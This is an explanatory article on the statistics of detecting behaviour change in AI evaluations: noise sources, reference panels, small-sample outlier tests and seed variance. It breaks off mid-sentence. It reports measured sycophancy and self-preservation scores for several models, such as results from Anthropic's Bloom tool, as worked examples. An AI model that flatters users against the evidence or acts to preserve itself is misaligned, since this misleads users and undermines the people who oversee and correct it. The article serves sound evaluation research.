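# Reference-model noise and the detection of behaviour change in AI evaluations

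## What it means to measure a model against reference models

People who test AI language models usually compare a model's score with a baseline, which may come from earlier releases, rival systems, copies retrained with the same recipe, or the same model a month earlier. The model being tested is the target model, and the models that supply the baseline make up the reference panel. The baseline scores also vary for reasons unrelated to any change in the target. This variation, called reference noise, determines how large a change in the target must be before an evaluator can distinguish it from chance.

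"Reference noise" is not yet a standard term. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, refers to the "noise floor" of benchmarks graded by an AI model, and *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation for AI agents, uses the same phrase. Papers on training use the term "seed variance". Other researchers run a null test, a comparison in which nothing has changed, to see how much apparent change noise alone produces.

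Suppose a new model is sycophantic in 20% of test conversations, meaning that it flatters users or agrees with them against the evidence, while nine earlier models average 12%. Whether this eight-point gap is evidence of a change depends on how many conversations the evaluator ran, how much the nine models differ from one another, who scored the conversations, and how often the new model's predecessor was sycophantic.

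### Suite, score and judge

An evaluation suite is the set of questions or scenarios that an evaluator puts to each model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has released a tool called Bloom that builds such suites automatically. One AI model studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios meant to bring it out, and then plays the user while the model being tested responds. A judge model reads each transcript and rates the presence of the behaviour from 1 to 10, and the headline number, the behaviour score, is the share of conversations that score 7 or more (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). Anthropic's published comparison used 100 conversations per suite and three suites per model.

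Because of the cut-off, a model whose conversations rise from 6 to 7 can double its behaviour score while behaving much as before. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, graded 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini models on five-point scales and found that pass-or-fail grades left 71% of the variation in behaviour unexplained.

An AI judge also needs to be checked against human judgement. On 40 transcripts that the Bloom team labelled by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's rankings correlated with the human rankings at 0.86. That is good agreement, but the sample is small and the team had tuned the judge's instructions on the mistakes of Claude models.

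### Three questions in one claim

The claim about sycophancy conflates three questions: whether the target differs from the panel's average, whether it falls outside the range of the panel's members, and whether it has changed from its own earlier version.

Suppose the nine earlier models score between 10% and 14%, with an average of 12%, and a new model scores 20%. The new model is eight points above the average and higher than all of them. If the earlier scores ran from 2% to 30% with the same average, a score of 20% would be unremarkable. To judge whether the new model stands out, an evaluator needs the between-model spread, which is the standard deviation of the models' true scores. The evaluator can use it to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which one further model drawn from the same population should fall, though this interval is wide with only nine models.

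Neither comparison shows whether behaviour changed from the predecessor to the new model. If the predecessor scored 19%, the rate has barely changed. If it scored 5%, the rate has quadrupled, though the new model may still be well within the panel's range.

Real scores, too, can fall within the range of other models while differing greatly from an earlier version's score. In Anthropic's Bloom results for self-preservation, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.10, which is inside the range of the other models because Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.07 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.87. A test against that range would not flag Opus 4.5, even though it scored 0.75 lower than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 0.85.

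The spread in scores among reference models depends on the test as much as on the models, so an evaluator cannot apply the spread from one test to another. Bloom's sycophancy scores include 0.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which The Decoder reported, eleven models approved of users' actions 38 to 55 percentage points more often than people did. Those results span 17 points, on a different measure of a related tendency.

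### Where the noise comes from

Question noise comes from which questions happen to be in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares it to two equally able pupils who sit different years' exams and get different marks because one exam was easier. Question noise affects even a model that always gives the same answer to a given question. On a test of 100 true-or-false questions, the score of a model that gets half of such questions right has a standard deviation of five, so the difference between 52 and 50 is well within the noise.

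Response noise is the variation between a model's answers to the same question. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each. Scores were steady for scenarios that nearly always or almost never drew out the behaviour, but could change between runs for those in between. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against reducing this noise by lowering the "temperature", the setting for randomness in word choice. In his true-or-false example, setting the temperature to zero removes the response noise but triples the variance between questions, which repeated runs cannot reduce.

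Rerunning a fixed question set shows response noise but not question noise. Bloom generates new scenarios for each suite, so its error bars, which show the standard deviation over three suites, reflect some of both. Three suites give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation, though.

Judge models, like human examiners, add noise in two ways: they can score the same answer differently each time, and they can consistently favour or penalise certain kinds of answer. Gupta and colleagues had judge models score the same transcripts five times. Claude Sonnet 4 almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied a good deal. A consistent judge can still be biased. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that when three judges scored responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted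 for 43.8% of the variance in the result. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels a judge's harshness if it applies equally to every model, but not if it applies to one model in particular. Asking more questions does not remove this second kind of bias. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, Anand calculates that going from 30 questions to 80 lowers the smallest difference a single judge can detect only from 0.63 to 0.54 on a scale of 0 to 5. His panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which makes the problem look worse. When the judges instead picked the better of two answers, their biases towards particular models almost vanished, but they favoured whichever answer came first.

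A developer who trains two models by the same recipe, but with different random starting points or data orders, gets two different models. This variation is called seed noise. Wang points out that a training seed can shift a model's results on many questions at once, so its effects do not cancel across questions as random variation in separate answers does. More precise measurement gives a better estimate for each model but does not reduce the spread between models.

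The last source of noise is the test setup, which includes the server, the prompt format and the harness, the software that feeds questions to the model and runs its tools. Messing cites one experiment in which formatting alone moved accuracy by 76 points, and another in which the computing infrastructure produced standard deviations of up to nine points even at temperature zero. He found a much smaller effect in his own test, where four wordings of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Because the effect varies so much, an evaluator has to measure it. The setup can also hide noise. Anand found that a gateway between his software and the judges had stored earlier replies and returned identical copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

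| Source of noise | More questions | More repeats | More reference models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question noise | Shrinks | No effect | No effect if all models face the same questions |
| Response noise | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks in the panel's average |
| Judge changing its mind | Shrinks | Shrinks, if the judge scores each repeat afresh | Shrinks in the panel's average |
| Judge's leaning towards one model | No effect | No effect | Remains in the target's score; needs more judges |
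| Seed noise | No effect | No effect | Shrinks in the average of retrained copies |
| Between-model spread | No effect | No effect | The average becomes more exact; the spread stays |
| Test setup | No effect | No effect | No effect; needs an identical or deliberately varied setup |

More reference models only ever improve the panel's side of the comparison. The target is still a single model, with its own seed.

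### How large a shift a test can find

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the observed score and the one that an endless supply of similar questions would give. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, with rate p over n independent conversations, Miller gives it as

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Suppose each model in the opening claim had 100 conversations. The new model's 20% has a standard error of 4.0 points, and an earlier model's 12% has one of 3.2 points. For the difference between two separately measured scores, the squares add:

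SE of difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

which comes to 5.2 points here. The gap of eight points is about one and a half standard errors, short of the usual standard of roughly two.

Because the squares add, leaving out a source of error makes the total look too small. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, measured both sources for a model answering questions in several languages. The choice of test questions gave a standard deviation of 1.24 points on average and repeated answering gave 0.76; the total was 1.47. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 that the simple formula gave. The formula can also understate the error for behaviour suites that contain several rewordings of one scenario. A paired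 comparison usually shrinks the error, because subtracting the scores question by question cancels differences in difficulty.

An evaluator can report a change that did not happen or miss one that did. The false-alarm rate is how often the test reports a change when nothing has changed. In *SPRING-5*, one comparison in eight still counted as a win when identical documentation was rerun. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) reports a cleaner null test, in which a judge compared two sets of answers from the same unchanged model on 220 prompts. The average difference was −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to +0.08, so the test correctly found no change.

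Power is how often a test reports a change of a given size when that change is present. A test that never reports a change raises no false alarms but has no power. For that reason, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can worsen a model's behaviour more broadly, ran its statistics on simulated data twice before working with a model, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size that the test had to recover.

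The two requirements together give the minimum detectable shift. Suppose noise alone scatters the measured difference around zero in a bell curve. To keep false alarms at 5%, counting both directions, the evaluator reports a change only when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true shift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would clear that bar only half the time. Four-fifths of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, so for 80% power the true shift must sit another 0.84 standard errors beyond the bar:

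Minimum detectable shift ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × SE of difference = 2.8 × SE of difference

Some published figures use a smaller multiplier. Anand's "minimum detectable difference" is 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to 50% power. His figure of 0.63 on MT-Bench would be 0.90 at 80% power.

With 100 conversations per model, the comparison with one earlier model at 12% can reliably detect shifts of about 14 points or more. If the true shift were eight points, the test would detect it about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take about 325 conversations per model. Even if both models had scored 12% on 100 conversations each, the 95% interval for the difference would have extended nine points either way. That nine-point margin is the equivalence bound, the largest change that such a "no difference" result leaves possible.

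A more general form shows what each remedy buys. For n questions and K answers per question from each model,

SE of difference = √( D/n + R/(nK) + C )

Here D is the variance, across questions, of the true gap between the two models, and R is the sum of their response variances. C covers everything that adding questions or repeats does not reduce: judge bias, differences in setup and, where relevant to the comparison, seed noise and between-model spread.

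Miller gives an example with C at zero, 198 questions and a paired comparison of two models whose success rates across questions have a correlation of 0.5. Taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable shift from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller mistakenly sets D at 1/9, when the stated correlation gives 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so repeats still help. But on Miller's inputs, even unlimited answers to the same 198 questions would only lower the minimum to about 6.6 points, while collecting one answer to each of 1,980 questions would lower it to about 4.2.

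More questions or repeats do not reduce C. If C contributes a standard deviation of three points, the minimum detectable shift cannot fall below 8.4 points, which is more than the gap in the sycophancy claim. Error bars that omit C keep narrowing as questions are added, so they become more misleading. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, standard errors computed the usual way were 53 to 70% smaller than those that also included variation from the judges and prompts.

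## How far outside a small panel a score must fall

Asking more questions does not shrink the between-model spread, so an evaluator has to judge whether a target stands out against whatever spread the panel has. In an invented example, nine earlier models average 12% on the sycophancy suite, as before, and the new model again scores 20%. The earlier models' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and each score has a measurement error of 1.5 points, which is about what 470 independent conversations give at a rate of 12%. Variances add, so the between-model spread is √(4² − 1.5²), or 3.7 points.

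### One case against a small sample

Neuropsychologists often compare one patient with brain damage to a small group of healthy people. Many used to treat the group's average and standard deviation as exact, and counted how many standard deviations the patient lay from the average. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that when samples are small, the distribution of the sample variance has a long right tail, so most samples show less than the true spread and make the patient look more unusual than they are.

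Crawford and Howell (1998), in *Comparing an Individual's Test Score Against Norms Derived From Small Samples*, proposed a test that applies just as well to one AI model and a small panel:

t = (target − mean) / ( s √(1 + 1/n) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the panel's n scores. The 1 under the root is there because the target is a single draw, which would differ from the average even if it were not unusual. The 1/n allows for error in the panel's average. The evaluator compares t with Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for the uncertainty in s.

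For nine references, s√(1 + 1/n) is 4 × 1.054, or 4.22 points. With eight degrees of freedom, 5% of the t-distribution lies beyond ±2.306, so the threshold is 2.306 × 4.22 = 9.7 points. To count as unusual, a new model has to score below 2.3% or above 21.7%, which are the ends of the panel's 95% prediction interval. Crawford and Garthwaite (2012), in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five methods for single cases that use a t-distribution. They found that Crawford and Howell's test and the prediction interval are equivalent as significance tests, and that both keep false alarms at the stated rate. The other three methods, which are equivalent to one another, raised even more false alarms than counting standard deviations.

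The new model's eight-point gap is therefore too small. Its t is 1.90, and a comparable model would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 9% of the time. Half of that, 4.7%, is the estimated share of comparable models that would score above 20%. This estimate is very imprecise because there are only nine references, and the method Rittmo and McIntosh describe gives a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 21%.

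More controls narrow that interval, but it can still be wide with 28 of them. The patient DF has brain damage that impairs her ability to recognise shapes, and researchers predicted that she would be less prone than other people to an illusion in which the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. When she relied on sight, her score for the illusion was 0.03. The 28 controls averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate a t of −1.72 and estimate that 4.8% of healthy people would score even lower, with an interval from 1% to 12.5%. The result is significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which was justified because the researchers had predicted the direction of the difference.

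The result in the sycophancy example also depends on this choice. If the evaluator had declared beforehand that only an increase would count, the threshold would have been 7.8 points, and a score of 20% would just have cleared it. Picking the direction after seeing the score doubles the false-alarm rate.

The table gives the thresholds for panels of other sizes with the same standard deviation of 4 points.

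| Reference models | Threshold (5%, two-sided) | Minimum detectable shift | False alarms if the rule is "two standard deviations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.2 points | 19.0 points | 17% |
| 9 | 9.7 points | 13.5 points | 9% |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 12.1 points | 7% |
| Unlimited | 7.8 points | 11.2 points | 5% |

The last column shows how often an evaluator who flags any model more than two standard deviations from the average would flag one by chance. With four references, two standard deviations correspond to a t of 2/√1.25, or 1.79. With three degrees of freedom, chance produces a t that large 17% of the time.

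With nine references, a shift must be 3.2 standard errors for the test to detect it with 80% power, instead of the usual 2.8, because s varies from one panel to the next. At 4.22 points per standard error, that is 13.5 points. If an otherwise typical model's sycophancy had doubled from 12% to 24%, the test would detect the change more often than not, but the evaluator could not rely on the test to do so.

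Enlarging the panel soon adds little power. Rittmo and McIntosh point out that power here depends on the population's standard deviation, which a larger control group estimates better but does not reduce. In their example, where the case lies two standard deviations below the average, a one-sided test with sixteen controls has 58% power. Beyond fifteen, each further control adds less than half a percentage point, and an unlimited number would give only 64%.

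### Why more questions barely help

Removing measurement error entirely would take unlimited conversations, and would lower s from 4 to 3.7 points and the threshold for nine references from 9.7 to 9.0. Quadrupling the conversations per model, from about 470 to 1,880, halves the measurement error and lowers the threshold to 9.2, but raises the total, including the target's conversations, from 4,700 to 18,800. Adding eleven more reference models at the original 470 conversations each lowers the threshold to 8.6, with fewer than 10,000 conversations in all.

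However, using too few questions makes a change in behaviour harder to detect. At 100 conversations per model, the measurement error is about 3.2 points, nearly as large as the spread between models, and the threshold rises to 12 points. Adding questions is worthwhile until the measurement error is well below the spread.

In multilingual tests by Sälevä and colleagues, a model's scores varied across languages with a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, depending on the model, while the measurement error within a language averaged no more than 1.5 points. These figures compare languages rather than models, but the same arithmetic applies. In a panel of models with similar proportions, eliminating measurement error would lower s by less than 3%.

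Evaluators can reduce the spread by choosing references that resemble the target more closely, such as models of similar size and age. Some of the methods that Rittmo and McIntosh review do this statistically, by adjusting the scores for covariates, which are measured characteristics of the controls such as their age. The gain depends on how well the covariate predicts the score. A covariate that correlates with the score at 0.3 removes less than 5% of the spread, and one that correlates at 0.7 removes nearly 30%, before allowing for the error in estimating the relationship from nine models. Matching or adjusting also changes what an unusual score means, because a model that is unusual for its size may be ordinary among models in general.

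Comparing the target with the panel's average and ignoring the range gives a much lower threshold. The standard error, which combines the target's measurement error with the uncertainty in the average, is then √(1.5² + 4²/9), or 2.0 points. The threshold is about 4 points from the average, and a score of 20% is well past it. Such a result supports the claim that the new model is more sycophantic than models of this kind are on average, which can help a buyer choosing between the new model and a typical alternative. But about 37% of ordinary models would also differ from the average by four points or more.

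The ordinary one-sample t-test, which many statistical packages offer first, is even more misleading. *Comparing a single (patient) score to controls*, on the CBU statistics Wiki, explains that this test treats the patient's score as a constant, whereas Crawford and Howell assume that it varies as much as the controls' scores do. In the sycophancy example, the one-sample test's threshold is 3.1 points. The test would flag nearly half of all ordinary models as outliers. With enough references and questions, it would flag practically every model, because hardly any model scores exactly the average.

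### Comparing changes instead of levels

Comparing changes in scores removes most of the spread between models. Suppose an evaluator tested the target's predecessor and the nine reference models in the spring, and tests the new model and the same nine references in the autumn. The evaluator then subtracts the panel's average change from the target's change.

Neuropsychologists have a test of this form for a patient's scores on two tasks, and an evaluator can put two dates in place of the two tasks. Rittmo and McIntosh call it the unstandardised difference test:

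t = (target's change − panel's average change) / ( s_d √(1 + 1/n) )

s_d² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

Here s₁ and s₂ are the panel's standard deviations in the two rounds, r is the correlation between the rounds, and s_d is the standard deviation of the references' changes. If the nine references are the same models in both rounds, a model that scored high in the spring will score high in the autumn, apart from measurement error. The correlation should then be 3.7²/4², or about 0.86. That makes s_d about 2.1 points, or √2 × 1.5, because each change includes the 1.5-point measurement error from both rounds. The threshold becomes 2.306 × 2.1 × 1.054, or about 5 points, and the minimum detectable shift becomes about 7 points. Both are roughly half what they are for a comparison of levels. Matching the rounds question by question would reduce them further.

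Suppose the predecessor scored 13% and the new model scores 22%, while the panel's average rose from 12% to 15% because the judge model's developer updated it. The new model is seven points above the panel's current average, which is below the 9.7-point threshold. It scores nine points higher than its predecessor, but three of those points probably came from the judge update. The remaining six exceed the threshold for changes, so the evaluator can report that the new model's behaviour differs from its predecessor's.

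That conclusion depends on the references having stayed the same. An evaluator who keeps downloaded copies of open-weight models can be fairly sure of this, but a company that serves a model over the internet may alter it. If the references' true rates had moved independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, s_d would rise to 2.9 and the threshold to about 7. The false-alarm rate would still be right, but a score past the threshold would now mean that the target had changed more than models of this kind usually do. Movement in a common direction is worse. If every developer in the panel trained its model to be less sycophantic and the average fell by four points, an unchanged target would appear to have become four points more sycophantic.

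Comparing changes also requires that drift in the judge or the setup shift every model's score by the same number of points. This may not hold even if the judge is equally strict with every model. For example, a judge that raises every rate by a quarter adds three points to a model at 12% and five to a model at 20%. If the two rounds correlate below 0.5, perhaps because the evaluator rewrote most of the scenarios, s_d exceeds s and comparing changes is less sensitive than comparing levels.

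If a rewritten suite uses a different scale, the evaluator has to convert each round's scores into standard deviations from the panel's average before subtracting, and the difference no longer follows a t-distribution exactly. Rittmo and McIntosh describe an approximate test that keeps false alarms close to the stated rate with as few as five controls, unless the case is extreme in both rounds. When an unchanged case was extreme in both, false-alarm rates in simulations reached 35%, at scores eight standard deviations from the average. They recommend a Bayesian version of the test for such cases, which in AI evaluation would be models that had always been outliers.

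### Uncertain spread, ranks and skewed scores

Nine scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. When s is 4 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from 2.7 to 7.7. Using the t-distribution accounts for this uncertainty in the false-alarm rate but not in the power, which depends on the true standard deviation. The minimum detectable shift is 13.5 points if the true standard deviation is 4, but it ranges from about 9 to 26 points over the whole interval. An evaluator with nine references therefore cannot say precisely how large a change would have gone undetected.

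These calculations assume that scores in the population follow a bell curve, but a rank test does not. The evaluator counts the references that score at least as high as the target, adds one, and divides by n + 1. In machine learning the result is called a conformal p-value, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) analyses its use for finding outliers. If the target is an ordinary member of the population, each of the n + 1 models has the same chance of scoring highest. With nine references, a target that beats them all therefore gets a p-value of 1/10, the smallest possible however extreme its score. A one-sided test at 5% needs at least 19 references, and a two-sided test needs at least 39.

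The t-test can reach the 5% significance level with nine references because it assumes scores follow a bell curve and uses that curve to estimate how rare a score of 22% would be, even if the highest reference scored only 18%. Bootstrapping only resamples the same few reference models.

The bell curve fits poorly for rates near 0 or 100%, where scores bunch near the limit and trail off on the other side. With four references averaging 12%, the lower threshold is −2.2%, so even a model that was never sycophantic could not count as unusually low. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues) examines how departures from the bell curve affect the test.

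A common remedy is to convert each rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit, and run the test on the log-odds. In the nine-model example, this moves the limits from 2.3% and 21.7% to roughly 5% and 26%. A new model scoring 23% would fall outside the limits on the percentage scale but within them on the log-odds scale. Nine scores are too few to show which scale fits better, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the target's result.

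### Related models

The test treats the references as independent draws, but several of them may come from one developer or descend from one base model. The usual correction is the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / ( 1 + (n − 1)ρ )

where ρ is the average correlation between members.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this measure to nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three test sets, two of which involve deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. A hundred people had already labelled every item. On the first set, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. At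 that correlation, adding more models cannot make the panel worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that a panel of 32 models was worth about two on the same measure.

*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) gives 1.6 for a panel of five. The calculation compares the models' votes with those expected by chance if every package were equally likely to get a yes. Models that correctly recognise the same packages also vote alike, so the figure probably overstates how far they share mistakes.

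These numbers describe errors on single items, but the effective size of the sycophancy panel depends on the correlation between whole-suite scores, which could be higher or lower. Effective size also depends on what is being estimated, even for the same judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* the effective number rises to between 2.3 and 3.8 when the task is to reproduce the spread of human opinion and not just the majority label. So an effective size from another task can only warn that this panel may be worth fewer independent models than it contains, and shouldn't be used as an estimate.

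The effect of correlation on the single-case test also depends on how the target is related to the references. If the target is as closely related to the references as they are to one another, whatever they all share cancels out of both the gap and s, and the test remains exact. If instead the nine references correlate at 0.39 with one another but not with the target, their scores sit closer together than those of unrelated models would. This makes s too small, and the references' average is only as reliable as an average of about two unrelated models. The nominal 5% test then raises false alarms about 15% of the time. To restore 5%, the threshold would have to rise from 9.7 to about 14 points.

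*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or a base architecture, and also when both were accurate overall. A panel of the best current models may therefore be less varied than its list of developers suggests.

Developers do not always disclose which model theirs descends from, either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents statistical tests of whether two models' weights, the numbers set during training, came from separate training runs. On 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, the tests reliably distinguished related pairs from unrelated ones. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Meta's Llama 2. The tests need access to the weights, so they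 cannot be used on most commercial models.

If an evaluator suspects that scores are correlated within model families but cannot measure the correlation, a cautious approach is to average the scores within each family and treat each average as one reference. Nine references from four developers would then make a panel of four. If the standard deviation between families is still 4 points, the threshold is 14.2 points.

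### Thirty behaviours at once

Evaluators usually test more than one behaviour. If they run thirty independent tests, each at the 5% level, and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, and the average number of false alarms is 1.5. Correlation between the tests doesn't change that average, but it can cause one unlucky panel to produce several false alarms together.

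The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by thirty. With nine references, this raises the threshold from 9.7 to 19.6 points, so a new model would have to be sycophantic in nearly 32% of conversations before the evaluator could report a change. The correction raises the threshold sharply for small panels because the t-distribution's heavy tails make very small p-values hard to reach.

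Controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the behaviours that the evaluator flags, is less strict. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) sets out the standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The evaluator sorts the thirty p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/30, and flags the first k behaviours. A behaviour that stands out alone still needs a p-value of at most 0.0017, which corresponds to 19.6 points. If five stand out together, each needs only 0.0083, or 14.7 points. The procedure therefore helps most when a model has changed in many ways at once.

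Neuropsychology has a precedent. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* used Crawford and Howell's test to compare a woman who had lifelong difficulty with numbers to controls on a series of measures, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to the results. The researchers chose this correction because stricter ones miss more true deficits.

The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with a particular kind of positive dependence, in which, roughly, the p-values tend to rise and fall together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* proves that rank-based p-values have this property when an evaluator compares many targets with one shared panel. The proof does not cover one target with thirty behaviours. Some behaviours may well move in opposite directions, since a model that refuses more requests will usually comply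 with fewer harmful ones. A stricter version of the procedure is valid under any form of dependence, but for thirty tests it divides every cut-off by about four. Rank tests are hardly usable here in any case, because flagging a single behaviour would require at least 599 references.

The evaluator could instead run one test on all the scores together. Rittmo and McIntosh describe several such tests based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of scores lies from the panel's averages after allowing for the correlations between scores. Estimating those correlations takes more references than behaviours, so a test with nine references can cover at most eight behaviours, and would have almost no power with eight.

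Hierarchical models instead estimate all the scores together, assuming that the true values come from a common distribution, and pull each estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how noisy it is. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, demonstrates the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the statistical model fitted the data, the estimates agreed with those from simpler methods and had narrower uncertainty intervals. The model also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST acknowledges that the method needs more assumptions than plain averaging, but offers some ways of checking them. The demonstration concerned precision and did not examine false alarms across many behaviours.

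In the comparison of changes, each relative change has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Suppose one of the thirty behaviours shows a relative change of six points. If the true changes across all thirty have a standard deviation of only 1 point, a hierarchical model reduces that estimate to about one point, because the observed change is probably mostly noise. If they have a standard deviation of 5 points, the model reduces it only to about five.

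This method protects against chance extremes without any explicit correction, but it relies on the changes forming a single bell curve. They do not when a model has changed in only one behaviour. If that behaviour's true shift were 15 points, the 29 unchanged behaviours would pull the estimate down to about nine. An evaluator who expects isolated changes should assume a distribution with heavier tails, which keeps large estimates closer to their measured values.

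## Models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds

Retrained copies of a single model are the most similar reference models an evaluator could use, but their scores still differ. The copies differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Models from different recipes also differ in their seeds, so seed noise is part of the spread in scores between models in any panel, and choosing more similar references cannot remove it.

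### Gender bias in 25 copies of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, each with different starting weights and a different order of training data. They tested each copy for gender bias on Winogender, a set of template sentences about 60 occupations. A small classifier trained on top of each copy predicted whom a pronoun referred to. The bias score is the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's tendency to favour male or female pronouns and the share of men and women in that job in the United States.

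The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the seed. The average scores over five classifiers per copy were 0.45 ± 0.11. If the choice of copy had made no difference, these averages would have varied by only ± 0.05, so most of the variation came from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text. Accuracy on the same sentences varied little (62.6% ± 1.2), so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have thought the copies were interchangeable.

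Sellam and colleagues then trained 25 new classifiers on each of five copies. The classifiers trained on one copy averaged 0.37 and those trained on another averaged 0.57, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.009). These two copies differ in bias, but the training method cannot be the reason, because it was the same for both.

Seed noise was also larger on questions unlike the training data. The team fine-tuned the copies (trained them further) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, two copies with different pretraining seeds gave the same answer 90% of the time. On questions that catch models relying on superficial cues, they agreed 82% of the time, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

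### Ten 7-billion-parameter models

BERT is tiny by current standards. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with ten models of 7 billion parameters, using the architecture of Meta's Llama 2. They trained each model on the same 210 billion tokens (word fragments) in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They saved 21 checkpoints (copies of the weights at successive points in training) from each run and tested them all on 13 benchmarks.

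The table gives the standard deviation across the ten models, averaged over the 21 checkpoints. Madaan and colleagues compared these figures with 95% confidence margins for the choice of questions and concluded that seed noise was generally well below them. But a 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors, while the seed figures are single standard deviations, so the comparison makes seed noise look relatively smaller. The third column gives the margins divided by 1.96, which puts both kinds of noise on the same scale.

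| Benchmark (number of questions) | Seed standard deviation, points | Standard error from questions, points | Minimum detectable shift between recipes, one model each |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (100) | 2.15 | 4.23 | 8.5 |
| HumanEval (164) | 1.11 | 2.03 | 4.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (6,511) | 0.87 | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (1,165) | 0.80 | 1.40 | 3.2 |
| AGIEval (2,546) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
| Natural Questions (3,610) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 2.4 |
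| MMLU (14,042) | 0.57 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| SIQA (1,954) | 0.55 | 1.13 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA (11,313) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.6 |
| PIQA (1,838) | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.6 |
| MATH (5,000) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| MMLU, reworded (14,042) | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (10,042) | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.8 |

On this scale, seed noise exceeds question noise in five of the fourteen rows, all for benchmarks with thousands of questions. An evaluator who reported only the usual error bar on BIG-Bench Hard would omit the larger source of variation.

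The last column assumes that a developer trains one model with each of two recipes and compares them on the same questions. The difference between two models has a standard deviation √2 times that of one model, and a shift must be 2.8 times this larger standard deviation to be detected with 80% power. The minimum detectable shift is therefore about four times the seed standard deviation. For HumanEval, a set of programming problems on which these models averaged 12%, that is 4.4 points. At the final checkpoint, the standard deviation on HumanEval was 1.75 points, which raises the minimum to about 7. That standard deviation is itself uncertain because it was estimated from only ten models, and its 95% interval is 1.2 to 3.2 points.

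Part of the spread on short benchmarks would disappear with more questions. Ten equally able models would score differently on COPA's 100 questions because each would get different ones wrong. But a shortage of questions cannot explain the spread on BIG-Bench Hard, where the copies' scores differ more than on ARC-Challenge despite over five times as many questions.

Seed noise also depends on the question format. On standard MMLU, where a model has to give the letter of the right answer, these models scored 26%, about what guessing among four options would give. When Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, the average rose to 37% and the seed standard deviation fell from 0.57 to 0.22 points. Much of the noise on the standard version was therefore specific to a format that the models had not yet learned to use.

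### Checkpoint noise as a cheap substitute

Training ten models to learn how much they vary is expensive, so researchers at the Allen Institute for AI looked for a substitute. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained twenty models of 1 billion parameters, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and compared three kinds of noise:

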